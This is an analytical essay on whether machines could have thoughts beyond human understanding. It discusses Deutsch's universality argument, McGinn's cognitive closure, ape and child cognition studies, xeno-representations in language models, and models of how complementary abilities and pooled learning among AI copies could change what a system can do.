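The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, argues that nobody will ever find a kind of inference beyond people. Machines might be faster, remember more and have better senses, but in Deutsch's view no machine could have a thought that a person couldn't.

### The universality argument

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives the argument in a few lines. Its steps are roughly these:

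1. Thinking is a physical process, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program that a universal computer can run.
3. Therefore, a person can do any thinking that another mind can do, apart from limits of speed and memory.
4. Technology can make people's speed and memory equal to those of any other mind.

A universal, or Turing-complete, computer can run any program, and it needs very few basic operations. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that only reads a symbol, writes a symbol and moves one square along a tape, following a fixed table of rules. He based it on a human clerk doing sums on squared paper, so a person can carry out the same steps.

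The first premise is less secure than it looks. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) notes that Deutsch's proof from the 1980s concerned quantum computation, which is a broader notion than Turing's. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, so the two differ only in speed, but the difference can be enormous. Describing the state of a quantum computer with 50 qubits, its basic units of information, can take 2^50 numbers. A person writing down one number a second would need about 36 million years to finish.

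In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Deutsch says the proof shows only that if quantum theory is true, then Turing's conjecture is true in physics, and that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI. He also expects a better theory to replace quantum theory eventually. The argument as a whole is not a theorem about minds, but its first premise is still reasonable, since nobody has found a brain process that a computer couldn't simulate in principle.

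### Time and memory

A person doing one operation a second would need about 31,700 years to do a trillion operations. A computer doing a billion operations a second would finish in 17 minutes. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a person working through the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 by hand at the same speed would spend about 500 years on one token. If she made one mistake in every 10,000 operations, she would make 1.6 million mistakes in that time.

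The post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he writes that if people lack only speed and memory, they can understand things with the help of computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch adds that people could use the technology behind any faster mind to speed up their own thinking. Some limits also apply to every mind. A salesman who has to visit 30 cities can choose from about 4.4 × 10^30 round trips, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 10,000 times the age of the universe.

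This is a good reply to the fear that machines must leave people behind forever. But a person who needs a computer for a task can't do it unaided, so under the fourth premise machines can still have non-human abilities, though these don't differ in kind from human ones.

One reader of the post on universal explainers objects that limited memory restricts which theories a person can entertain, and that this amounts to a difference in quality. Another replies that people can create more memory when they need it. However, writing things down doesn't increase how much someone can consider at once. An engineer can look up any page of a 40,000-page manual, but she may never notice that page 312 contradicts page 38,000 unless she has some reason to read them together.

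### Following the steps without understanding them

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass him messages in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write replies so good that they think he speaks the language. Searle concluded that carrying out a program is not enough for understanding. Likewise, a woman who works through another mind's program with a pencil might write down its greatest discovery without understanding it.

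Searle compared the idea that the mind is a program with older metaphors based on steam engines and telegraphs. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch replies that the idea isn't a metaphor, because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. Even if he is right, the woman with the pencil would not understand the discovery, although the simulated mind might.

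He gives a better reply in the interview with Patel. Suppose that love or mathematical insight depends on a special part of the brain, and someone is born without it. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it, and the person would then feel love or have mathematical insight, rather than follow instructions about it.

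But this reply shows only that a person could *become* able to think the new thought. Deutsch also guesses that an ape could run a fully human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If a brain already has every ability it could gain from such changes, then apes already understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch doesn't believe that, so computational universality can't be what sets people apart. He needs a further claim about the software that human brains already run.

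### The claim that people can explain anything

Deutsch also claims that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He thinks a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and Ruthenis takes a similar view of general intelligence. The Deep Dish's *Book review The Beginning of Infinity* summarises Deutsch's view as being that once a mind can create explanations, there is no limit to what it can explain.

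In conversation with Naval, Deutsch says that being universal means being able to get to any idea and criticise it. An aeronautical engineer can consider making wings out of paper and reject the idea without building anything. Evolution can't skip steps like this, because every intermediate animal has to survive. Human thought does differ from evolution in this way, but being able to skip steps doesn't guarantee being able to reach every idea.

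Patel tests the claim on people who struggle with ordinary tasks. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which includes people who can't add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asks whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answers that they could learn to, because they lack knowledge and culture rather than brain hardware. Patel objects that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests an inherited difference. Deutsch suggests that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share. This is possible, but he doesn't identify the trait, and inheritance is the simpler explanation. Inherited differences would not refute Deutsch if they were only in speed and memory.

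Deutsch's main argument is that believing some things are beyond human understanding is no better than believing in the supernatural. If parts of the world made sense only to superhuman minds, he writes in *The Beginning of Infinity*, we might as well have kept the Greek myths. But a process could be entirely natural and still be too complicated, or too unlike anything familiar, for a human brain to understand.

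Deutsch gives Patel a stronger version, that anyone who says a problem is insoluble has to explain why, because otherwise they could say the same about any problem. Mathematicians have met this standard by proving that some questions are undecidable, and Deutsch notes that people can still understand a great deal about an undecidable function. The demand is fair, but it applies to Deutsch's own claim too. Nobody knows how human minds create explanations, so nobody can explain why that process should have no limits. Deutsch accepts that his claim is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it.

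### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn offered an explanation of the kind Deutsch asks for in a 1989 article, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* In McGinn's terms, a mind is cognitively closed to something if none of its ways of forming concepts can lead to an understanding of it. He argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness:

1. People learn about consciousness by introspection, which doesn't show them the brain.
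2. They learn about the brain by perception, which doesn't show them consciousness.
3. Theories that people infer from what they perceive contain only more concepts of the same physical kind.
4. Therefore, no human way of forming concepts leads to the property that connects the two.

McGinn thought the missing property was natural and that a different sort of mind might understand it, so the charge that he believed in the supernatural doesn't apply.

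The third premise is the weakest. Physicists started from tracks and flashes that anyone could see and ended up with quantum states, which resemble nothing anyone has perceived. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that a monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This makes closure less likely in McGinn's own example, but it isn't evidence against closure for questions that people can't ask, since they would never notice them.

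### The comparison with other animals

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The mathematician Richard Hamming noted that dogs can smell and hear things that people can't, and suggested that perhaps there are also thoughts that people can't think.

Hamming's comparison weakens his argument, because people have learned a great deal about things they can't sense. Nobody can see radio waves, but physicists understand them at least as well as they understand visible light.

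Rees's comparison is harder to answer. Deutsch replies that animals don't explain anything, so a chimpanzee isn't an example of a mind that can explain things only up to a certain point. Patel gives the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen another cat do this. Deutsch thinks a sophisticated program in the cat's genes could produce this behaviour, and would lead the next cat to do the same. He contrasts this with a dog that is stuck in a bush and only shakes itself, because it has no concept of briefly making matters worse to get free.

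The answer depends on whether the line between animals and people is as sharp as Deutsch says. Patel points out that if a cat has a little creativity, then creativity can be limited, and human creativity might be limited too. One reader of the post on universal explainers makes a similar argument from his own childhood. He says that in kindergarten he could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, but without knowing why he was doing them. He did grow up to understand them, though, which no chimpanzee has done.

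### The claim that humans are not general intelligences

In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that humans are not general intelligences, because a general agent must be able to learn anything another agent can, and machines can learn some things that no human can. The examples include estimating what people look like from their speech, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and telling whether someone smokes from a picture of the back of their eye.

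Yampolskiy quotes a stricter example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and neighbouring fibres mostly carry signals from neighbouring points of a scene. LeCun says that if a surgeon connected these fibres to the brain in a random order, even in infancy, the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as it normally does.

Nobody has done the experiment, but even if LeCun is right, a person with a written record of the signals and enough time could still work out the original order, because neighbouring points of a scene usually have similar brightness. Comparing all of the roughly 500 billion pairs of fibres would take nearly 16,000 years at one pair a second. The person would then know what was in the scene without seeing it. LeCun's example shows that the visual cortex is specialised, but it doesn't show that a scrambled picture is beyond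 human reasoning.

Yampolskiy's other examples may also come down to many weak clues. But people do badly at some tasks for reasons besides speed. Yampolskiy quotes Chollet's example of the traveling salesman problem in reverse. People are good at finding short routes, but when they have to find the longest one, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining city. Anyone can learn that rule in a minute, so the failure shows a bias in untaught people rather than a limit on what people can learn.

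Yampolskiy also claims that an AI combining all the narrow abilities machines had in 2020 would outperform any person on average across all possible problems, and that choosing among many algorithms would exempt it from the no-free-lunch theorem. This would support the composition hypothesis, but it is mistaken because a system that chooses between algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem covers it too.

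*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) reaches Yampolskiy's conclusion by a different argument. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, isn't good at chess compared with a computer, and that writing a program that beats him is no longer hard. People think he is good only because other people are worse. In the same way, the paper argues, people think their own intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

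Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

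Neither humans nor machines can learn every possible rule. Just 300 yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 2^300 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical system could store a separate answer for each combination, so any mind has to rely on regularities and ignore almost all possible rules. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this and conclude that AI should specialise too. Their claim that human intelligence isn't general "in any meaningful way" therefore rests on a standard that nothing could meet. If general intelligence is a matter of degree, people have a great deal of it even though they can't learn every rule.

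### Concepts that only a model has

A direct way to settle the dispute would be to find a concept in a machine that people can't grasp. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose looking for such concepts in language models. They use M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to human concepts. The rest are xeno-representations:

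X = M \ H

An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas, such as a mermaid, doesn't belong in X. One hypothetical example of what might belong is a feature in a model that activates for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might say that each case involves an expectation that turns out to be wrong. The model might be grouping them by something more exact that nobody has a word or concept for.

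#### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with a piece of set theory:

1. Any set of a model's internal states is a possible distinction, between the states in the set and the states outside it.
2. If there are infinitely many states, there are too many such sets to put in a list, even an infinitely long one.
3. Every description in words, mathematics or code is a finite string of symbols, and an infinite list could include all such strings.
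4. Therefore, some possible distinctions have no description.

Real models store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, and a person could in principle describe any distinction by listing the states it includes. But there are far too few short descriptions to cover every distinction. A tiny network with ten units, each either on or off, has 2^10, or 1,024, states and 2^1,024 possible distinctions, which is about 10^308. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows only about 10^148 descriptions of up to 100 characters, so fewer than one distinction in 10^160 can have a description that short.

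But ten light switches also have 1,024 states and 10^308 possible distinctions, and nobody thinks they have concepts beyond human understanding. Almost all of these distinctions are arbitrary collections of states that the system never uses. Pierucci and colleagues agree, and say that only an empirical study can show which distinctions a trained model represents.

The argument is also hard to apply to real models, because a model's parameters and code are a finite description of everything it computes. Any distinction a model uses therefore has a description, even if it is billions of numbers long. The argument proves that there could be distinctions people can't easily express, but it doesn't show that any trained model has one, or that people couldn't learn the ones it has.

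#### How to look for one

Pierucci and colleagues have a good reason to think that researchers could have missed concepts that humans lack. Most methods for studying a model's internal workings start with a human concept, such as deception or refusal, and search only for activity that matches it.

Their alternative is to start with the model's activity and leave its meaning until last. Researchers would first look for a pattern that recurs reliably across many texts. They would then strengthen or remove it and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. The measured change could be something odd, such as how often the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a". To check that the pattern has an effect of its own, they would compare it with random changes of the same size, and test it on data they had not used to find it. They could express the strength of the evidence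 as a ratio:

Bayes factor = P(results | the pattern has a specific effect) ÷ P(results | any disturbance would do this)

A factor of 20 would mean that the results were 20 times as probable if the pattern mattered as if it didn't. Researchers would also map which other patterns it lies close to before trying to interpret it. If the pattern stayed stable but every interpretation of it was weak or unstable, it would be a candidate for a xeno-representation.

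Pierucci and colleagues have not yet run these experiments on a model. The last step is the hardest to interpret, because failing to explain a pattern might mean only that nobody has thought of the right concept yet. Before mathematicians invented imaginary numbers, nobody could have explained a pattern that tracked them. The study of AlphaZero suggests a stricter test, in which researchers would show people many cases where the pattern was active and many where it wasn't, give them plenty of practice, and see whether they could predict new cases. If they could, the pattern would be a new concept that people can learn.

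Language models learn mostly from human writing, so Pierucci and colleagues expect the models' concepts to overlap heavily with human ones. The overlap might shrink if developers trained AI agents to cooperate and rewarded them only for results. In earlier experiments, Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that agents could invent codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela found that agents that began with ordinary language drifted away from it under this sort of training. But a code that people can't read may still express ideas they can understand, just as wartime ciphers carry messages about ships and fuel.

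### Empty regions on the map of minds

Another approach is to map existing minds and look for gaps. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) presents three such maps. The first covers engineered tissues and living things without brains, such as slime moulds, arranged by spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development. The second covers animals, robots and AI systems, arranged by computational complexity, how strongly they interact, and agency, which roughly means acting to keep oneself going. The third covers pairs of people and AI systems. On all three maps, known minds form clusters with large empty regions between them.

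Solé and colleagues explain the gaps in different ways. They say the empty regions on the map of brainless life are possible but unreached, because evolution has tried few of the workable designs and laboratories favour familiar materials. But in their general discussion, they describe the gaps as signs of deep constraints and trade-offs. On the map of animals and machines, a wide gap separates living things from AI systems, which have high computational complexity but little agency. Part of the reason is that developers can copy, pause and restart a machine, so its survival doesn't depend on what it does.

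The third map has the best evidence that a gap can be temporary. The region for pairs that combine a cognitively complex AI with rich conversation was mostly empty until language models appeared. Twenty years ago, nobody could have told from the map whether such pairs were impossible or only required a new invention.

An empty region of the maps is a reason to try building something that would fit there, but it isn't evidence about whether that would work. The maps also have no measured distances, and their axes come from properties that researchers already recognise. A mind with an unfamiliar ability might appear in a crowded cluster because none of the axes measures what makes it different.

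### A proof that people could follow

Mathematics is one way to test whether AI has begun to produce ideas that people can't understand. In November 2026 a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-unsolved problem about quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

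The conjecture is about how many times a computer has to read its data to answer a yes-or-no question. On some specially structured inputs, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one, for example 30 instead of a billion. The theorem rules out such a saving on most random inputs.

Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has also verified it. The experts did more than confirm each step, which the man in Searle's room might do without understanding the proof.

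This fits Deutsch's view well, because experts could follow the proof in the same month that the system found it, even though the problem had long been open. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish ideas that people were unlikely to think of from ideas that people can't have, and this proof is the first kind. They ask whether people will one day be able to check AI's discoveries without understanding them, but experts soon understood this one.

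This is only one case, however, and people were always likely to understand the proof, because they had posed the question in their own terms and the model had learned its mathematics largely from human work. A xeno-representation could also have guided the search without appearing in the finished proof, just as a mathematician's hunches don't appear in a published paper. A proof that passed every computer check but that specialists still couldn't understand after years of study would be better evidence against Deutsch, though he could still say that they needed more time.

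## How one added ability could change the whole

A machine could have an ability that no person could ever learn and gain very little from it. The value of an added ability is what the whole can do with it minus what the whole can do without it:

value of ability *a* = V(S with *a*) − V(S)

Here S is the set of abilities the system already has, and V is any measure of what a system can do, such as Legg and Hutter's score or the number of jobs it can finish. The value depends on both S and *a*, so the same ability can be worth a lot to one system and nothing to another.

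Suppose an explorer on a snowfield can feel which way is north. If she has no map, the sense adds only the small task of pointing north. If she has a map, the sense also makes it more useful, because she can line it up with the ground in fog. If fog was all that kept her in her tent, the sense removes a bottleneck, and she can travel on all thirty days of the month instead of the ten clear ones. The sense also partly replaces memory for landmarks, so she can manage with a much worse memory for them than other travellers need. But if she already has a compass, the sense adds almost nothing. And if she has food for only fifteen days of travel, she gains five days rather than twenty.

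The map and the sense of north show complementarity, which means that having one ability makes the other more valuable. The relation is symmetrical. If the map raises the value of the sense by some amount, then the sense raises the value of the map by the same amount, because both increases equal

V(S with both) − V(S with map) − V(S with sense) + V(S)

It is therefore easy to give too much credit to whichever ability is added last. An explorer who gained a sense of north after years of owning a map would say that the sense had transformed her travels, while an explorer born with that sense would say the same of her first map.

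### A firm whose weakest workers raise its output

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, work through an example in which the least able workers add a great deal. It is a model of firms, so applying it to the parts of one mind is only an analogy. The firms need both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores 1 and 9. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in the two skills:

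competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5.

Output also depends on the number of workers, *m*, and on their average coordination, *c*, which is how well they work together:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

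The middle term is the benefit of dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of keeping everyone informed, which keeps rising if *c* is below 1. Coders and writers each have a coordination of 0.75.

A coder produces 3.6 units alone and 5.0 in a firm of six coders. In a firm of three coders and three writers, each worker produces 13.8, although no one's skills have improved. By the same formula, a writer adds 4.9 units to total output by joining six other writers and 35 by joining six coders.

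Imas and colleagues then add two coordinators, who score only 1 in each skill but have a coordination of 0.97. A coordinator working alone would produce 2.3 units, less than anyone else. Twelve specialists in two firms produce 165.3 units. Adding one coordinator to each firm raises the total to 182.0, an increase of about 8.3 units per coordinator, even though the coordinators' poor skills lower each firm's competence from 5 to 4.4.

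Coordination also determines how large a firm should be. Output per worker is highest when

*m* = 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1

Better coding or writing doesn't change the best firm size, because it multiplies output by the same factor in small and large firms. The table gives the best size for several levels of coordination and the output per worker that the formula implies for a firm with a competence of 5.

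| Average coordination | Best size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.97 | 57.3 | 24.7 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 28.8 |

Raising coordination from 0.97 to 0.99 triples the best firm size, and once coordination reaches 1, a larger firm is always better. Output per worker, however, rises smoothly up to that threshold and slowly beyond it. With a coordination of 1.05, a firm of a million workers would produce about 57 units per worker, only twice the figure at the threshold.

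When AI agents in the model coordinate well enough to pass 1, they also replace some of the human coordinators, while all the coders and writers keep their jobs. The coordinators have the same abilities as before, but the firms that use AI no longer need them.

Imas and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and call the output formula "a little 'ad hoc'". The gain in competence from mixing coders and writers depends on using the harmonic mean, since a coder alone would already score 5 on the arithmetic mean. The mixed firm averages 5 because its workers divide a fixed amount of time between coding and writing, whereas a mind that was excellent at both might use each at full strength when it needed to. Still, in a mind as in a firm, a part's score when tested alone can be a very bad guide to its value. For example, a metacognitive process that only reported failed memory searches would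 do no task by itself, but it might prevent mistakes in many other processes.

### The precedent of apes and humans

Human evolution is the best-known case in which changes to a mind greatly increased what it could do. Human brains are about three times as large as those of great apes, and people have language, mathematics and science. One explanation is that evolution gave people greater general intelligence. Another is that it added particular skills for learning from one another, and that these led to the other abilities.

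In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues compared the two explanations by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two quantities. Six were social, such as using someone's gesture to find a reward. The percentages show the average share of responses that were correct.

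| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and were far ahead on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues argue that more general intelligence would have put the children ahead by about the same amount on both. On this view, children start with an advantage in learning from others and use it to acquire everything else.

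The comparison is less decisive than it looks in the table. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers matched animals with four times as much experience, and humans may still have a general advantage that shows up later. The children had also been talking for about a year, and all the experimenters were human. Herrmann and colleagues themselves suggest that the distinctive human ability might instead be understanding hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts, because children did better than apes on three of the four tasks about physical causes.

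The tasks may also be too coarse to measure general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, and the monkeys did about as well as apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). Ravens also do about as well as apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

#### A puzzle that builds on itself

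The advantage of social learning should be greatest when each discovery depends on earlier ones. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) tested this with a box that opened in three stages. Pushing a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. Apes and monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while children got larger and more attractive stickers at each stage.

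Four groups of chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours each. Of the 33 chimpanzees, one reached the last stage and four others reached the second. A group of capuchin monkeys had it for 53 hours, and none got past the second stage. Eight small groups of children aged three and four had only two and a half hours, but 15 of the 35 children reached the last stage.

The children helped one another. Dean and colleagues counted 23 occasions when a child taught another, always using words, and 215 when a child gave away a sticker. The researchers saw no teaching or gifts among the other animals. All 15 children who reached the last stage had been taught, had received gifts or had mostly copied what they had just seen. Of the eight who didn't open even the first stage, seven had none of this support.

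In another part of the experiment, Dean and colleagues taught one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to open all three stages of the box, then returned her to her group. The others did little better than before. Knowing how to open the box was much less useful to a group whose members were poor at learning from one another.

Later work complicates both halves of this result. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine reached the last stage, so children of this age can solve the puzzle without help, and the difference between 9 and the 15 in the groups is small enough to be chance. However, only 16 reached the first stage, compared with 27 in the groups, so company may mainly have encouraged children to start. Children tested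 alone also still have what they learned from other people before the test, which by age four is a great deal.

Chimpanzees can also copy more than the first experiment suggests. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees a machine that released peanuts. To work it, an animal had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. None of them managed this in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each group, 14 others learned the skill. All 14 had first watched at least nine successes, though another chimpanzee watched 406 and never succeeded.

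Chimpanzees therefore seem to have the ability to copy a new skill, but not to do it reliably. That could still be enough to explain a large difference in culture. Suppose a group invents one useful technique in each generation, and each existing technique has a chance *p* of surviving into the next. The number of techniques settles at

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

This gives 2 techniques if half survive, 10 if 90% survive and 100 if 99% survive. Raising the survival rate from 90% to 99% therefore gives the culture ten times as many techniques. The formula leaves out a lot, such as inventions that build on earlier ones, but it has the same shape as the formula for the best size of a firm because in both, something that limits growth almost disappears as a score approaches 1.

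#### Social learning or a general increase?

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, defend the general explanation. They argue that human brains can store more information and pass more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning, and that this increase produced new kinds of thinking. For instance, an animal that can keep only three items in mind can't recognise that ABAB is a repeating pattern, but one that can keep four might. They interpret the three-stage box in the same way. Some chimpanzees and capuchins could learn the shorter solutions from others, so they may have lacked the capacity for a longer one rather than a special talent for imitation.

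This explanation applies to mathematics and tool-making as easily as to social life, but it accounts less well for the toddlers who were so far ahead on social tasks and no better on physical ones. Still, social learning draws on general abilities. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) showed 167 children a better way to open a puzzle box than the one they had learned. Most switched, and a general ability to change approach seemed to help. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports that most chimpanzees in a similar experiment kept their old method until the researchers made it much less efficient.

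Evolution may also have improved both kinds of ability together. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016, *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*) found that Sumatrans were better at solving problems in zoos, where conditions were similar for both species. The researchers suggest that selection for learning from others also improves learning alone. The role of teaching is just as unclear, since it could be a cause of a growing culture or, as *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses, a consequence of one.

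The evidence fits complementarity better than either explanation alone. A larger memory lets a child copy a longer procedure, and copying gives the child more worth remembering. Language makes both more useful, because one person can describe a danger that another has never seen. Although Cantlon and Piantadosi favour the general explanation, they say that better social reasoning would help little unless the systems for learning, memory and inference could use its results.

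The human case therefore shows that minds with similar scores on many tasks can end up able to do very different things, but not that one new ability was responsible. Much of the benefit came from knowledge that other people had built up. The first person with an excellent talent for learning from others would have had almost nothing to learn, because other people did not yet know much.

### Pooling what copies learn

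The digital advantage closest to social learning is that identical copies of a model can pool what they learn. By itself, pooling lets them do hardly any new tasks. It mainly makes the ability to learn more valuable, and if the copies can't learn from their work, they have nothing to pool.

Pooling experience also helps in fields where relevant cases are rare. If a disease affects one patient in 100,000 and a doctor sees 20 patients a day, the doctor will meet a case about once in 20 years of work. A thousand copies of an AI doctor, each seeing 20 patients a day, would meet one every five days on average, and all of them could learn from every case.

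Replacement may be the largest effect in the long run. Copies that pooled their learning would not need lessons, textbooks or apprenticeships to pass on a skill, and *p* in the formula for culture could be very close to 1.

Imas and colleagues give similar reasons why AI agents might avoid the limits on human firms. People have limited attention, lose information when they hand work over, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one model can share a complete record of their work and pursue the same goal. But so far, teams of AI agents do not coordinate nearly this well. Imas and colleagues infer a coordination value far below 1 from Ord's results, but the teams in those results did not pool what they learned, so we can't tell from them how well pooling would work.

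Pooling what many copies of a program learn might make a collection of narrow abilities generally intelligent, but only if the copies can learn new kinds of tasks. A thousand copies of a chess program that pooled their games would only become a better chess program. If the copies could learn other tasks, however, the first to solve a problem could pass the solution on to all the others, which would greatly reduce the number of new problems each copy faced. This wouldn't explain how the first copy solved a new problem, so the objection about unforeseen tasks remains. But a slow and clumsy way of finding new skills might be good enough if the whole system needed to find each skill only once. A practical difficulty is that the changes from very different kinds of learning can cancel out, as they sometimes do in merged models.

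### When something else holds the system back

The gain from an added ability can also be small. In the firm example, suppose a coder working alone became ten times better at coding, raising the coding score from 9 to 90. Competence would rise only from 1.8 to 1.98, because the coder would still be a poor writer. Raising the writing score from 1 to 2 instead would bring competence to 3.3. A superhuman ability can have little effect if the system was already good enough at that task and something else was limiting it.

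Pooling has several likely bottlenecks. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their experiences are not independent. If *n* copies each learn an estimate of the same quantity, and the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of *r*, the average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the mistakes of 1,000 copies of a model have a correlation, *r*, of 0.1, the copies are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. Developers could lower the correlation by giving the copies different work, but not if the mistakes come from something the model misunderstood before anyone copied it.

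More copies also can't speed up some kinds of experience. If plant breeders spend eight years of a ten-year programme waiting for plants to grow and two years studying the results, instant learning would only shorten the programme to eight years. More copies could study more fields at once, which might save a generation or two of plants, but each generation would take just as long to grow.

The gain may also be smaller because a model trained on much of the internet has already learned from millions of people. Pooling would therefore add least on subjects that people have written about extensively. It would probably add more in work that people learn mainly by doing, such as repairing old machinery.

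These limits may well keep the gain small, but they don't apply equally in every field. A system that writes software can test its work in seconds, and developers can give each copy a different program to work on. Pooling might therefore bring large benefits in software long before it brings noticeable ones in farming or medicine.

### Predicting from a list of human faculties

Tests of single abilities can mislead forecasters even about existing systems. Nobody in the firm example has a competence above 1.8, so an AI agent that scored 3 for both coding and writing would beat every person there when tested alone. But a team of coders and writers, with a competence of 5, would still beat a team of the agent's copies if both were equally well coordinated. Imas and colleagues add that an economy close to a threshold could reorganise after an improvement in coordination "too small to register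 on any benchmark", while one far from it could change little even after large gains in skill.

A list of human faculties may leave out the ability that matters most. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities nor Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties include pooling. That omission is reasonable in a description of people but serious in a forecast about machines. Herrmann and colleagues' results show how much such an omission can matter. Someone who tested toddlers and chimpanzees only on space, quantities and causes would have found them equal, with no reason to expect one of the two species to build cities. Even the social tasks would have helped little unless the forecaster knew how much a culture can accumulate.

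The same list may include abilities that a different mind can do without. A system that passed skills directly to its copies could lose little in working with them if it explained those skills badly in words, although it would still need words to work with people. Similarly, a complete, searchable record of past work might replace much of what human memory does. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such substitutes may fail on long projects, but a low score on the list doesn't show whether they do. Even a high score wouldn't show what the system could do with an ability the list omits.

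Measuring the whole with and without a part is more informative. Researchers can already do this for memory, tools or communication by switching them off and repeating the same work. For teams, Imas and colleagues recommend measuring how output changes as developers add identical copies, with the same amount of computation for each copy. Neither method works for an ability that nobody has built, so the most useful evidence there is about what currently limits the system and whether the new ability would change it. For example, before anyone finds a good way to pool what copies have learned, researchers could measure how much a single copy learns from its work and how much different copies' mistakes overlap.
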